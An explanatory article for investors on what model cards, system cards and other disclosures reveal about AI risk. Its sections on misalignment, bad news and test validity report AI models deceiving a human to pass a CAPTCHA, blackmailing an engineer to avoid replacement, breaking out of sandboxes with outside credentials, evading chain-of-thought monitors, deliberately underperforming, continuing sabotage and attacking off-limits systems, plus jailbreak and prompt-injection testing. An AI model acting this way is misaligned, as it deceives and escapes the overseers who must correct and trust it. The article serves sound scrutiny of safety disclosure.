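# AI risk disclosure: what shareholders can and cannot learn from model cards and transparency reports

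## What investors need to know about AI risk, and who publishes it

AI risk disclosure is the information that companies publish about how their AI products can cause harm and what they do to prevent it. The subject has grown with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to a request. Developers of generative AI publish model cards, which describe a single AI model, transparency reports, which cover a whole company's policies, and several other kinds of document. They write most of these for engineers, customers or regulators, but shareholders read them too, because they lose money if a product goes badly wrong. Some shareholders have asked for more, and boards have often replied that the existing documents are enough.

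### Shareholders and boards

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. In the United States, state law puts a board of directors in charge, shareholders elect the directors, and the board leaves daily business to officers such as the chief executive. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) that directors and officers have interests of their own, and that shareholders lose when those interests diverge from theirs. These losses are called agency costs. Voting rights are one remedy and disclosure is another, since shareholders do not see managers at work and have to judge them largely by what they publish.

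Shareholders vote at an annual meeting, which few attend. Most vote by proxy, which means they authorise someone else to cast their votes as they instruct. Before the meeting, the company sends out a proxy statement setting out the matters up for a vote. It generally includes short biographies of board candidates, according to *Prepping for Proxy Season*, a primer from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers. When directors are up for election, it also covers executive pay, according to *Annual Meetings and Proxy Requirements* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

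A shareholder proposal is a measure that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's shareholder meeting, such as a request that the company publish a report on the risks of its AI. SEC Rule 14a-8, which dates from 1942, requires a public company to print eligible proposals in its proxy statement. A board that objects to a proposal prints its reasons beside it in an opposition statement. Nearly all proposals are written as requests because the SEC concluded long ago that state law generally does not let shareholders dictate what a company does. Even a majority vote for a request is not binding, though directors who ignore it face the same voters at the next board election.

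Shareholders' voting power is not always proportional to the money they invest. Alphabet and Meta have dual-class shares, which give founders and executives outsize voting power (Insurance Journal, 2026). Makinde and Lee (2026), who work for the Canadian investor group SHARE, report in *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* that SHARE asked Alphabet in 2025 to assess how its AI-driven targeted advertising affects human rights. The proposal won 14.3% of the overall vote but 37.7% of the independent vote, which excludes insiders' shares.

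Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that the number of AI-related proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026. Shareholders submitted 627 proposals on all subjects to US companies that year, and 398 came to a vote, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Shareholders may soon lose this route. On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. It also proposed to abolish notices of exempt solicitation, the filings in which a shareholder argues for a vote without collecting proxies. SEC staff had already stopped answering companies that ask whether they may leave a proposal out, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8*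 (2026). A&O Shearman expects lawsuits if the SEC goes ahead, and thinks the change is unlikely to affect the 2027 meetings.

### Model, system and product

A statement about AI risk may concern a model, a system or a product, and it matters which. A model is the trained network, which turns a request into an answer using a huge set of numbers tuned on text and other data. A system is the model plus its filters, its tools and the developer's standing instructions. A product is the service people use.

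Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for instance, is a language model that Google released on 12 November 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as a fast and economical model for everyday tasks. It runs in the Gemini app, a chatbot. On the day of its release, Stein (2026) announced in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* that it also runs in Google's search engine. Both products use the same model, but the systems around it differ. Search breaks a question into subtopics and runs several searches at once, a technique called query fan-out, so what the user reads depends on both the model and the web pages found.

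Models and products do not match one to one. Paying subscribers to the Gemini app can switch to Hydrogen, while free users get it only when needed and otherwise use Flash-Lite, according to T3's *Google's new AI model cuts hallucinations and promises faster responses*. In Search, Hydrogen is the default in AI Mode, the conversational part of the search engine. It also handles the hardest questions in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with ordinary search results. Google had not said which questions count as the hardest or which model answers the rest, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*. An outsider with a test result for Hydrogen therefore cannot work out how many AI Overviews it applies to.

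A model can also reach people through companies that had no part in making it. The card for an earlier model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, lists six distribution channels, including an interface that other firms use to build their own products. In *Achieving effective AI governance*, the British pension investor Railpen distinguishes developers, which design and produce AI, from deployers, which use it. Railpen thinks deployers typically get less attention from investors and regulators, although they face many of the same problems.

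### Hazard, exposure, consequence and control

The word "risk" covers four things that an investor needs to distinguish. In one well-known and embarrassing example, AI Overviews advised users to eat glue and rocks (Fortune, 2025).

A hazard is something that can cause harm, in this case a false and dangerous answer presented as fact. Testers can look for hazards before anyone uses the product.

Exposure is the number of people a hazard can reach, and how often. Google's AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users by May 2026, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Pichai (2026), who runs both Google and Alphabet, put AI Mode above 1 billion and the Gemini app at 950 million in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By late October the app had reached a billion, according to the Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet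 stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). These figures can't be added together, since the same person may use all three products. Pichai offered his figures to investors as evidence of growth. Investors can also use them to begin estimating exposure, but they would need error rates too, and his remarks contained none.

A made-up case shows how the estimate would go. Suppose that a billion people ask ten questions each in a month, that one answer in ten million is dangerous, and that one reader in a hundred acts on a dangerous answer:

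10,000,000,000 answers × 1/10,000,000 = 1,000 dangerous answers a month

1,000 dangerous answers × 1/100 = 10 people a month who act on one

At this scale, an error rate that would look negligible in a laboratory test still harms a small but steady number of people. If the true rate were ten times higher, ten times as many people would be harmed, and a test of a few thousand questions could not tell the two rates apart.

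Consequence is what happens when a person encounters the hazard. Most people who read that they should eat rocks presumably laughed, but wrong information about mushrooms can do more harm. Railpen cites AI-generated pictures and foraging books that people used to identify wild mushrooms, with at least one case of poisoning. The company also faces consequences, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers.

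A control is anything that makes the hazard rarer, the exposure smaller or the consequence milder. Extra training may make false answers rarer. An age limit reduces exposure, whatever the reason for it. Google, for example, offers Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its larger models, in AI Mode only to certain subscribers aged 18 or over. Some controls are introduced only after something has gone wrong. Apple disabled an iPhone feature in 2025 after it had put false news alerts under the logos of real news organisations, and the US National Eating Disorders Association shut down a chatbot that had given weight-loss advice to people seeking help with eating disorders. Users and shareholders bear the residual risk, which is whatever risk remains once the controls are in place.

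Someone must also be accountable for the controls. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline liable. But the company is not always held responsible. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, the authorities cleared Uber of criminal wrongdoing and charged the back-up driver. Railpen notes that lawyers still debate this decision.

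These distinctions give four questions to put to any document about AI risk:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How often, and to how many people?
3. At what cost to people, and at what cost to the company?
4. Do the controls work, and who answers for them?

An insurer would want the same answers before setting a premium, and insurers struggle to price AI risk. Railpen attributes this to the lack of historical data on how models perform and to how fast the technology changes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI, recorded 123 incidents for 2023, up 32.3% on the year before. But a count of reported incidents goes up when people use AI more or journalists pay more attention, as well as when products get worse. Without the number of uses to divide by, investors cannot use the count to answer the second question.

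### Harm to the public and loss to the company

The third question has two parts because one of the two costs often occurs without the other. In two cases that Railpen describes, fraudsters used AI to imitate the voices of senior executives and persuaded employees to transfer €220,000 and $25 million. The deceived firms bore the losses. Unless a court or regulator intervenes, the company whose software produced the voice pays nothing. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that one party creates and another pays.

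Conversely, Google's chatbot Bard, a forerunner of the Gemini app, once made a factual error that hurt hardly anyone, and Alphabet's shares fell 9% in a day, a paper loss of about $100 billion. Railpen cites the episode as a sign of what AI risk can do to a company's value, but grants that long-term effects are hard to demonstrate. Railpen is right to be cautious. Alphabet's shares fell by about 9% again on 28 October 2026, after quarterly results in which revenue was some 0.3% below analysts' expectations and profit was down on the year before. A fall in the share price measures how far investors have changed their minds about future profits, so it is a poor measure of harm.

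Harm to the public becomes a loss to the company mainly through law and reputation. Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank almost €700,000 for using AI to analyse the voices of customers who called it, partly because the customers had not consented. Where no law applies, or nobody can trace the harm to its source, the company may never bear a loss.

Makinde and Lee sort investors' concerns accordingly. They class legal costs and customer loyalty under financial materiality, which concerns the single company. Bias and the denial of services such as loans or health insurance come under impact materiality, which concerns people and the environment. Effects on employment and on the productivity of the economy come under systemic materiality, which concerns many companies at once. (In US securities law "material" has a narrower meaning, which turns on what a reasonable investor would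 consider important.)

One reason for investors to look beyond a single company is that most large investors own a small part of nearly everything. Railpen, which manages over £34 billion for more than 350,000 pension scheme members, describes itself as a universal owner, exposed to risks that it cannot diversify away. *Universal Owners*, a reading guide from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, cites a 2011 paper from the UN Environment Programme's finance initiative for the underlying argument that one holding's externalities affect the same investor's other holdings through higher taxes, insurance premiums and input prices. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and one of them, an AI developer, saves $100 million by skipping a safeguard. If the resulting fraud costs other listed companies $300 million, the fund gains $1 million and loses $3 million. The Shareholder Commons,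 which campaigns on behalf of diversified investors, made this case against Meta in a 2023 press release on Business Wire, arguing that Meta's own diversified shareholders ultimately bear the costs it imposes on the wider economy.

The argument is sound but limited. A fund that wants the highest profit across all its holdings might also want them to compete less, which would be bad for customers. And a harm affects the portfolio's returns only if it reduces some other company's profits. A teenager's distress or a wrongly refused loan may not, so an investor who cares about such things also needs an ethical reason. People have long disagreed about whether these harms are shareholders' business at all. In 1951 SEC staff let the Greyhound bus company leave out a proposal that it consider ending racially segregated seating in the South, because they considered general social questions an improper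 subject for a shareholder vote.

The Congressional Research Service lists among agency costs the tendency of managers to be more cautious than diversified shareholders would like. A fund with a thousand holdings can absorb the failure of one product launch, but it cannot diversify away damage that spreads to the rest of its portfolio. Such a fund can therefore use disclosure that separates the company's own losses from the costs to everyone else.

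### The documents a shareholder can consult

Six kinds of document bear on the four questions. The developer writes most of them.

| Document | Author | Intended reader | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (one model) | Developer | Engineers, customers, researchers | At a model's release, with later updates |
| System card (a model with its safeguards) | Developer | Researchers, policymakers, the press | At a major release |
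| Transparency report (company-wide policies and enforcement) | Developer | The general public, policymakers | Usually yearly |
| Legally required report | Developer | Regulators, in some cases the public | As the particular law sets |
| Securities filing | Company management and board | Investors | Yearly and quarterly, and after major events |
| Impact assessment (effects on particular groups of people) | Company or a consultant it hires | Management, affected groups, sometimes the public | No fixed interval |

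Model cards and annual filings follow different schedules. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists at least seven cards dated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, a span of ten weeks. An annual filing has to cover all the models released or retired during its year, so a shareholder who wants to compare the two must first find out which models were in which products, and when. Only the securities filing is written mainly for investors, while model cards are written mainly for engineers.

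## What model cards and system cards contain

A model card is a developer's document describing an AI model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is longer, also covers the model's safeguards, and usually reports the safety tests the developer ran before release. Developers use the two names loosely. For example, the introduction to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes the phrase "this model card". Google calls its documents model cards but puts many of its safety results in a separate report. Shareholders therefore can't rely on a document's title to tell what it covers.

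### The original model card

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which appeared in 2019. They had much narrower models than today's chatbots in mind. One of their two worked examples detected smiles in photographs, and the other scored online comments for toxicity. Developers often passed such models on without explaining what they were for or which people they served badly. Mitchell and colleagues wanted a short document to accompany each model, with nine headings:

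| Heading | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses it rules out |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may change performance |
| Metrics | How the developer measures performance, and why that way |
| Evaluation data | The data used for testing |
| Training data | The data used for building the model, where the developer can disclose it |
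| Quantitative analyses | Test results, broken down by the factors above |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Anything else a user ought to know |

Breaking down results by group was the most important part of the proposal, because a model can work badly for one group and still have a good average. For example, a face recognition model that is right 99% of the time for five-sixths of the population and 75% of the time for the rest would have an average accuracy of 95%.

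Mitchell and colleagues wrote for engineers, buyers, policymakers and the people affected by a model's decisions, but did not list investors among their intended readers.

Cards for generative AI have since moved away from this design. According to the blog post *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read*, the leading developers have stopped describing how they build their models because of competitive pressure, and their cards now mostly cover safety testing.

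### Why developers turned to system cards

A model does nothing until someone puts it into a product. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, compares it to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. The paper credits Meta with formalising the system card. Meta argued that risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product, which implies that a card on the model alone is not enough. It has published 22 system cards for ordinary users, mainly on the systems that choose and rank what people see on Facebook and Instagram.

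The argument applies more strongly to generative AI. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email does little damage by itself, but with access to a mailbox it can send that email to thousands of people. Conversely, a filter can block a dangerous answer that the model would have given.

OpenAI turned the system card into a safety document with its GPT-4 card in March 2023. Meta had used system cards to explain how everyday systems work. OpenAI's card described what testers had got the model to do before release and which safeguards the company had added. In the best-known test, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment.

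OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their major models. Microsoft publishes similar documents, called Transparency Notes, for its Copilot products. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect the lack of a common format to confuse companies comparing products. Among other remedies, they propose giving each known AI hazard a standard number, as security specialists already do with software flaws.

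### Two documents from late 2026

Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model on 30 September 2026, and Google DeepMind dates the current model card 13 October. The blogger thezvi reviewed this card and a longer safety report in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. The two models make a fair comparison because, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave them the same overall score.

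Anthropic's November 2026 system card includes tests on biology and autonomy. It covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser restrictions and limited access.

### Intended use, training data and benchmark scores

Mitchell and colleagues meant the "intended use" section to rule out some uses, but it rules out few for a general-purpose model. thezvi summarises Argon's intended uses as everything where more intelligence is useful. Google's safety policies are more specific and forbid, for example, medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The most useful item for a shareholder is the list of products and services that will offer the model. Argon's list includes the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google Search, the interface for outside developers and Google's business service.

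A card's contents can change after publication. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a trip or changing a company's code).

OpenAI and Google say little about training data. OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Google names the usual kinds of source. In 2025, Anthropic described its training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet and non-public data, an account that the software developer Willison, in *System Card*, called "expected vague". These descriptions give shareholders almost no information for assessing the risk of copyright or privacy claims.

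Benchmark scores are more common. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks measure ability. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, Google reported at launch that Argon scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, and 51.3% on AutomationBench, which tests common business functions from start to finish. The AutomationBench score was the highest on the leaderboard, but Argon still missed nearly half the marks, so a customer needs someone to check its work.

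Some benchmarks measure how often a model hallucinates, or presents made-up facts as true. Citing Google's safety documents, thezvi reports that Argon's hallucination rate is down by more than two-thirds. Artificial Analysis put the rate at 15% for Argon and 54% for Astra. It counts only the questions that a model fails to get right, and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, so the figure for Astra does not mean that half its answers are false.

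### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers test refusals by sending the model requests that their policies forbid it to fulfil, then scoring the answers. OpenAI drew its main test set from real conversations, choosing cases that its existing models handled badly. It reports the share of answers that stay within its policies, and found that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also checks whether the model refuses harmless requests. Separate tests for users under 18 cover six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and Astra improved on all six.

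A non-specialist can tell from these scores whether one model did better or worse than another, but not how often a user will get a bad answer. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

In its model card for Argon, Google reports better scores than before for safety, tone and refusals. It also describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and states that the results "satisfied required launch thresholds". thezvi did not find this reassuring. Readers learn little from that statement if they don't know the thresholds. He also accuses Google of switching the comparison model, from Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures to Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scores better.

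A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it is trained to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra with a fixed set of such prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity. Another AI model wrote them, and half came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, to see whether the defences would hold against unfamiliar attacks. In a harder version, the attacker reads each reply and adjusts its approach, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts. This is a demanding standard. If a model resisted each attempt with a probability of 99%, and the attempts were independent, its chance of surviving a hundred of them would be:

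0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So a determined attacker would usually get through. Astra did better than earlier models on both versions of the test.

Prompt injection is a related attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. It matters to any business that lets an agent read its email. OpenAI reports that resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

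OpenAI ran the main refusal tests and the jailbreak tests on the model without the extra filters that protect the public product, but it left the protections for teenagers on for the under-18 tests. A system card can therefore contain results for both the model alone and the whole system, and the reader has to check which one each result describes.

### Biological, cyber and autonomy risk

For the most serious hazards, each developer has a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Google the Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. All three contain thresholds, and whether the model has crossed one is often the most important information in a card.

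Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Google is less definite about Argon. It cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching three thresholds: help with high-impact cyberattacks, information that could contribute to severe biological harm, and the ability to evade human oversight. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has crossed them, but it means the tests no longer provide reassurance.

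In one such test, Anthropic asked participants to use Mythos 5.2 to work on a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. thezvi quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging which ideas were new. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the next biology threshold. thezvi agrees, but would like to know what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

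Thezvi disputes the card's conclusion on autonomy. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI research. Anthropic stated in the card that its use of the model did not have this effect. But thezvi cites a central estimate of a 1.88-fold speedup, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and notes that 32 of 100 re-runs of the calculation gave two or more. The best guess is therefore below two, but it is hard to be confident in that. According to thezvi, Anthropic updated its S-1, the registration document for a sale of shares to the public, the day after the release, telling investors that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models. Investors who relied on the card alone would have had the impression that the threshold had not been met.

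### Misalignment

A model is misaligned when it pursues something that its developer or user did not intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and gave them over 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

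This looks like rapid progress and may well be. But the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Argon shows the same tendency. thezvi quotes its reasoning about whether to hijack a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The reasoning rejected the idea because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason suggests that the prospect of being observed may have influenced it.

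### Outside testers and the release decision

Developers run most of these tests themselves, but they also involve outside organisations. The security company Gray Swan worked with OpenAI on prompt injection tests for Astra. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the research organisations METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release.

Readers cannot tell from the names of outside evaluators alone how much those evaluators were able to do. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but METR had tested an early version that was better at such research than the released one, and some of the evidence it cited came from Anthropic. In thezvi's view, METR does not get to run many tests and relies on something close to anecdote.

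The companies made three different release decisions. OpenAI released Astra broadly despite its cyber rating, and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever the model uses tools. It had already tightened its internal controls after an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had paused internal work that did not comply. Google gave Argon first to trusted cyber defenders and planned to give paying customers access next. Anthropic released its model in two forms. When Fable 5.2 blocks a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead.

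The card's information on blocked requests is directly relevant to the business, because blocks disappoint customers. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. This is good news for shareholders if the company is right about the safeguards. The drop in blocks doesn't show that it is, because a filter that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

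### Length, detail and corrections

Google's model card for Argon has 14 pages, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has 217. The report's chapter on biology and related weapons takes up about ten pages, not much less than the entire model card. The report is not called a system card, but it has the content of one. A board that refers shareholders to "our model cards" may be referring them only to the 14 pages.

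System cards have grown quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to 120 pages in May 2025, nearly three times as long as the one before, as Willison noted. By June 2026, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had reached 319 pages. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a review by someone who regularly reads these documents, acknowledges skipping parts of it, and few shareholders will read more of the card than he did.

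Short cards can leave out too much. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the card for one of its cheaper models, does not fully describe known limitations or acceptable use, and refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. That card refers the reader to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, which in turn refers to the card for 3.5 Flash. A shareholder therefore has to open four documents to learn what the company considers acceptable use of one model.

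Cards also change after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after release because it had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 needed corrections after two days, including to figures labelled with the wrong model's name. Anthropic did not correct some test numbers in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 until September, although it had published the right ones elsewhere in August. Open corrections are to a developer's credit, but because cards change, anyone who quotes one, including a board, should give the date of the version.

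### Bad news that first appeared in cards

Model cards and system cards are partly marketing, but developers have also used them to publish embarrassing findings that outsiders could hardly have discovered.

The best-known example is the blackmail test in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Opus 4 threatened to expose him. Anthropic deliberately made the scenario artificial and extreme. The company could have kept the result private but published it, and it received news coverage around the world.

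Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Still, OpenAI had disclosed, in the same document that launched Astra, that one of its main controls was getting weaker. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reported the loss of visibility the next day, drawing on OpenAI's disclosures.

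Companies publish model and system cards when they release models, but incidents can happen at any time, so some bad news becomes public in other ways. In September 2026, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies, as Engadget recalled in its article on Argon.

### How far the cards answer the four questions

Model cards and system cards are most informative about what can go wrong. The Astra card alone covers hazards ranging from bad advice to teenagers to attacks on well-protected computer systems, including some that a shareholder would be unlikely to think of. However, the developer chooses which hazards to cover, and tends to choose those it can test before releasing a model.

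Model cards and system cards do not show how often things go wrong or how many people are affected. OpenAI built its tests from difficult cases, so their error rates cannot be used in the hypothetical calculation about a billion users. Results closer to everyday use are mostly given as comparisons, such as half as many flags or 55% fewer blocks, without the baseline figures needed to work out actual rates.

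The safety frameworks rank some dangers by severity, but a threshold for "severe harm" is not an estimate of how many people a failure would injure or how much it would cost the company.

Model cards and system cards give only partial evidence of whether the controls work. Jailbreak and prompt injection tests measure some controls directly, and OpenAI's account of its monitors shows that the results can be unwelcome. It is harder to tell who is accountable for the controls, because the developer writes the thresholds, interprets the evidence and decides whether to release the model. thezvi observes that all the leading companies increasingly run a range of tests and then form an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company that takes safety seriously and fails completely in one that only pretends to. So far he has found the main decisions reasonable, but he complains that no company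 is willing to commit itself to anything.

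## What a test result in a card says about real-world risk

Suppose a developer reports in a card that its model refused every dangerous request in a test. It is tempting to conclude that the risk is low, but this follows only if five other things are true:

1. The test resembles real use.
2. The testers drew out the model's full ability.
3. They tested the version that people now use.
4. The developer reported all its results.
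5. The model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

There is evidence against each of these five conditions, some of it from the developers themselves. Even a test that meets all five gives only a loose upper bound on the number of failures.

### Resemblance to real use

A better refusal score is weak evidence that users will see fewer bad answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compared two ways of predicting what a model does after release. One used "challenging prompts", the difficult cases behind the main refusal scores in OpenAI's cards. The other, deployment simulation, took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a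 release, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance.

Simulation's forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

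OpenAI used the same method for GPT-6 Astra, which received 34 serious flags in 54,218 coding tasks (0.063%), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.063% figure is close to a real failure rate, which cards rarely contain. But the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that the results do not directly measure safety among customers.

Small changes to a test can also change the result. The Astra card includes two tests of whether the model attacks computers outside its assignment, and a board could truthfully quote a rate of 0%, 0.4% or 12% from them. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted server that was off limits in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outsiders in 60 of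 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500.

In its work on other models, UK AISI found no case of a model sabotaging safety research unprompted. But in a test of whether models would continue sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time.

### The model's full ability

A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is reassuring only if the testers got the best out of the model (called elicitation) and the test is hard enough to separate a strong model from a weaker one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where the test was not hard enough. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology laboratory problems with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation that wrote the test,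 later used a harder format in which the model had to pick out all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Anyone who relied on the card would have missed this improvement, although SecureBio published its recommended format only after the card came out.

Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

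*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers often cannot tell whether a low score means the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to draw it out, or safeguards got in the way. OpenAI avoids the last problem in tests it runs without the product's filters. A model might also underperform on purpose, as Astra did when testers told it to.

### The version people use

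Outside testers have to start before a model is finished for their results to appear on release day. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, one of them a pre-release snapshot. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The company described that version as representative, and it may well have been, but a shareholder cannot check.

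Safeguards can change even when the model does not. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had revised the safeguards that limit the model's use in developing other AI models. Some of the concerns in the original card applied only to the earlier safeguards.

It can also be unclear which model produced an answer. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's own apps passed flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log. Most outside evaluators used the developer interface, which refused flagged prompts. They could count the refusal as a failure or retry the prompt on Opus 4.8. A published score for "Fable 5" might therefore describe one model or a mixture of two, while users of the apps got the mixture.

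The product keeps changing after release. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's instructions.

A developer's overall risk assessment may also change. In the June card, Anthropic (2026) put Fable 5's alignment risk at "very low", after correcting a summary that had called it "low". In September, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low", saying that incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

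### Selective reporting

A developer that runs many tests can publish only the flattering results. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases in which companies tried several variants of a model on the same performance benchmark, or compared their model with rivals' outdated scores. The researchers fear that the same could happen with safety results. Some developers already publish safety results only for a model with its safeguards in place, which makes it look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

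Current model cards report some unfavorable results, which makes it less likely that developers are hiding all of them. For example, OpenAI disclosed that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than its predecessor, and it included Apollo's doubts about Apollo's own evidence. But outsiders can't know how many tests a developer ran but didn't report.

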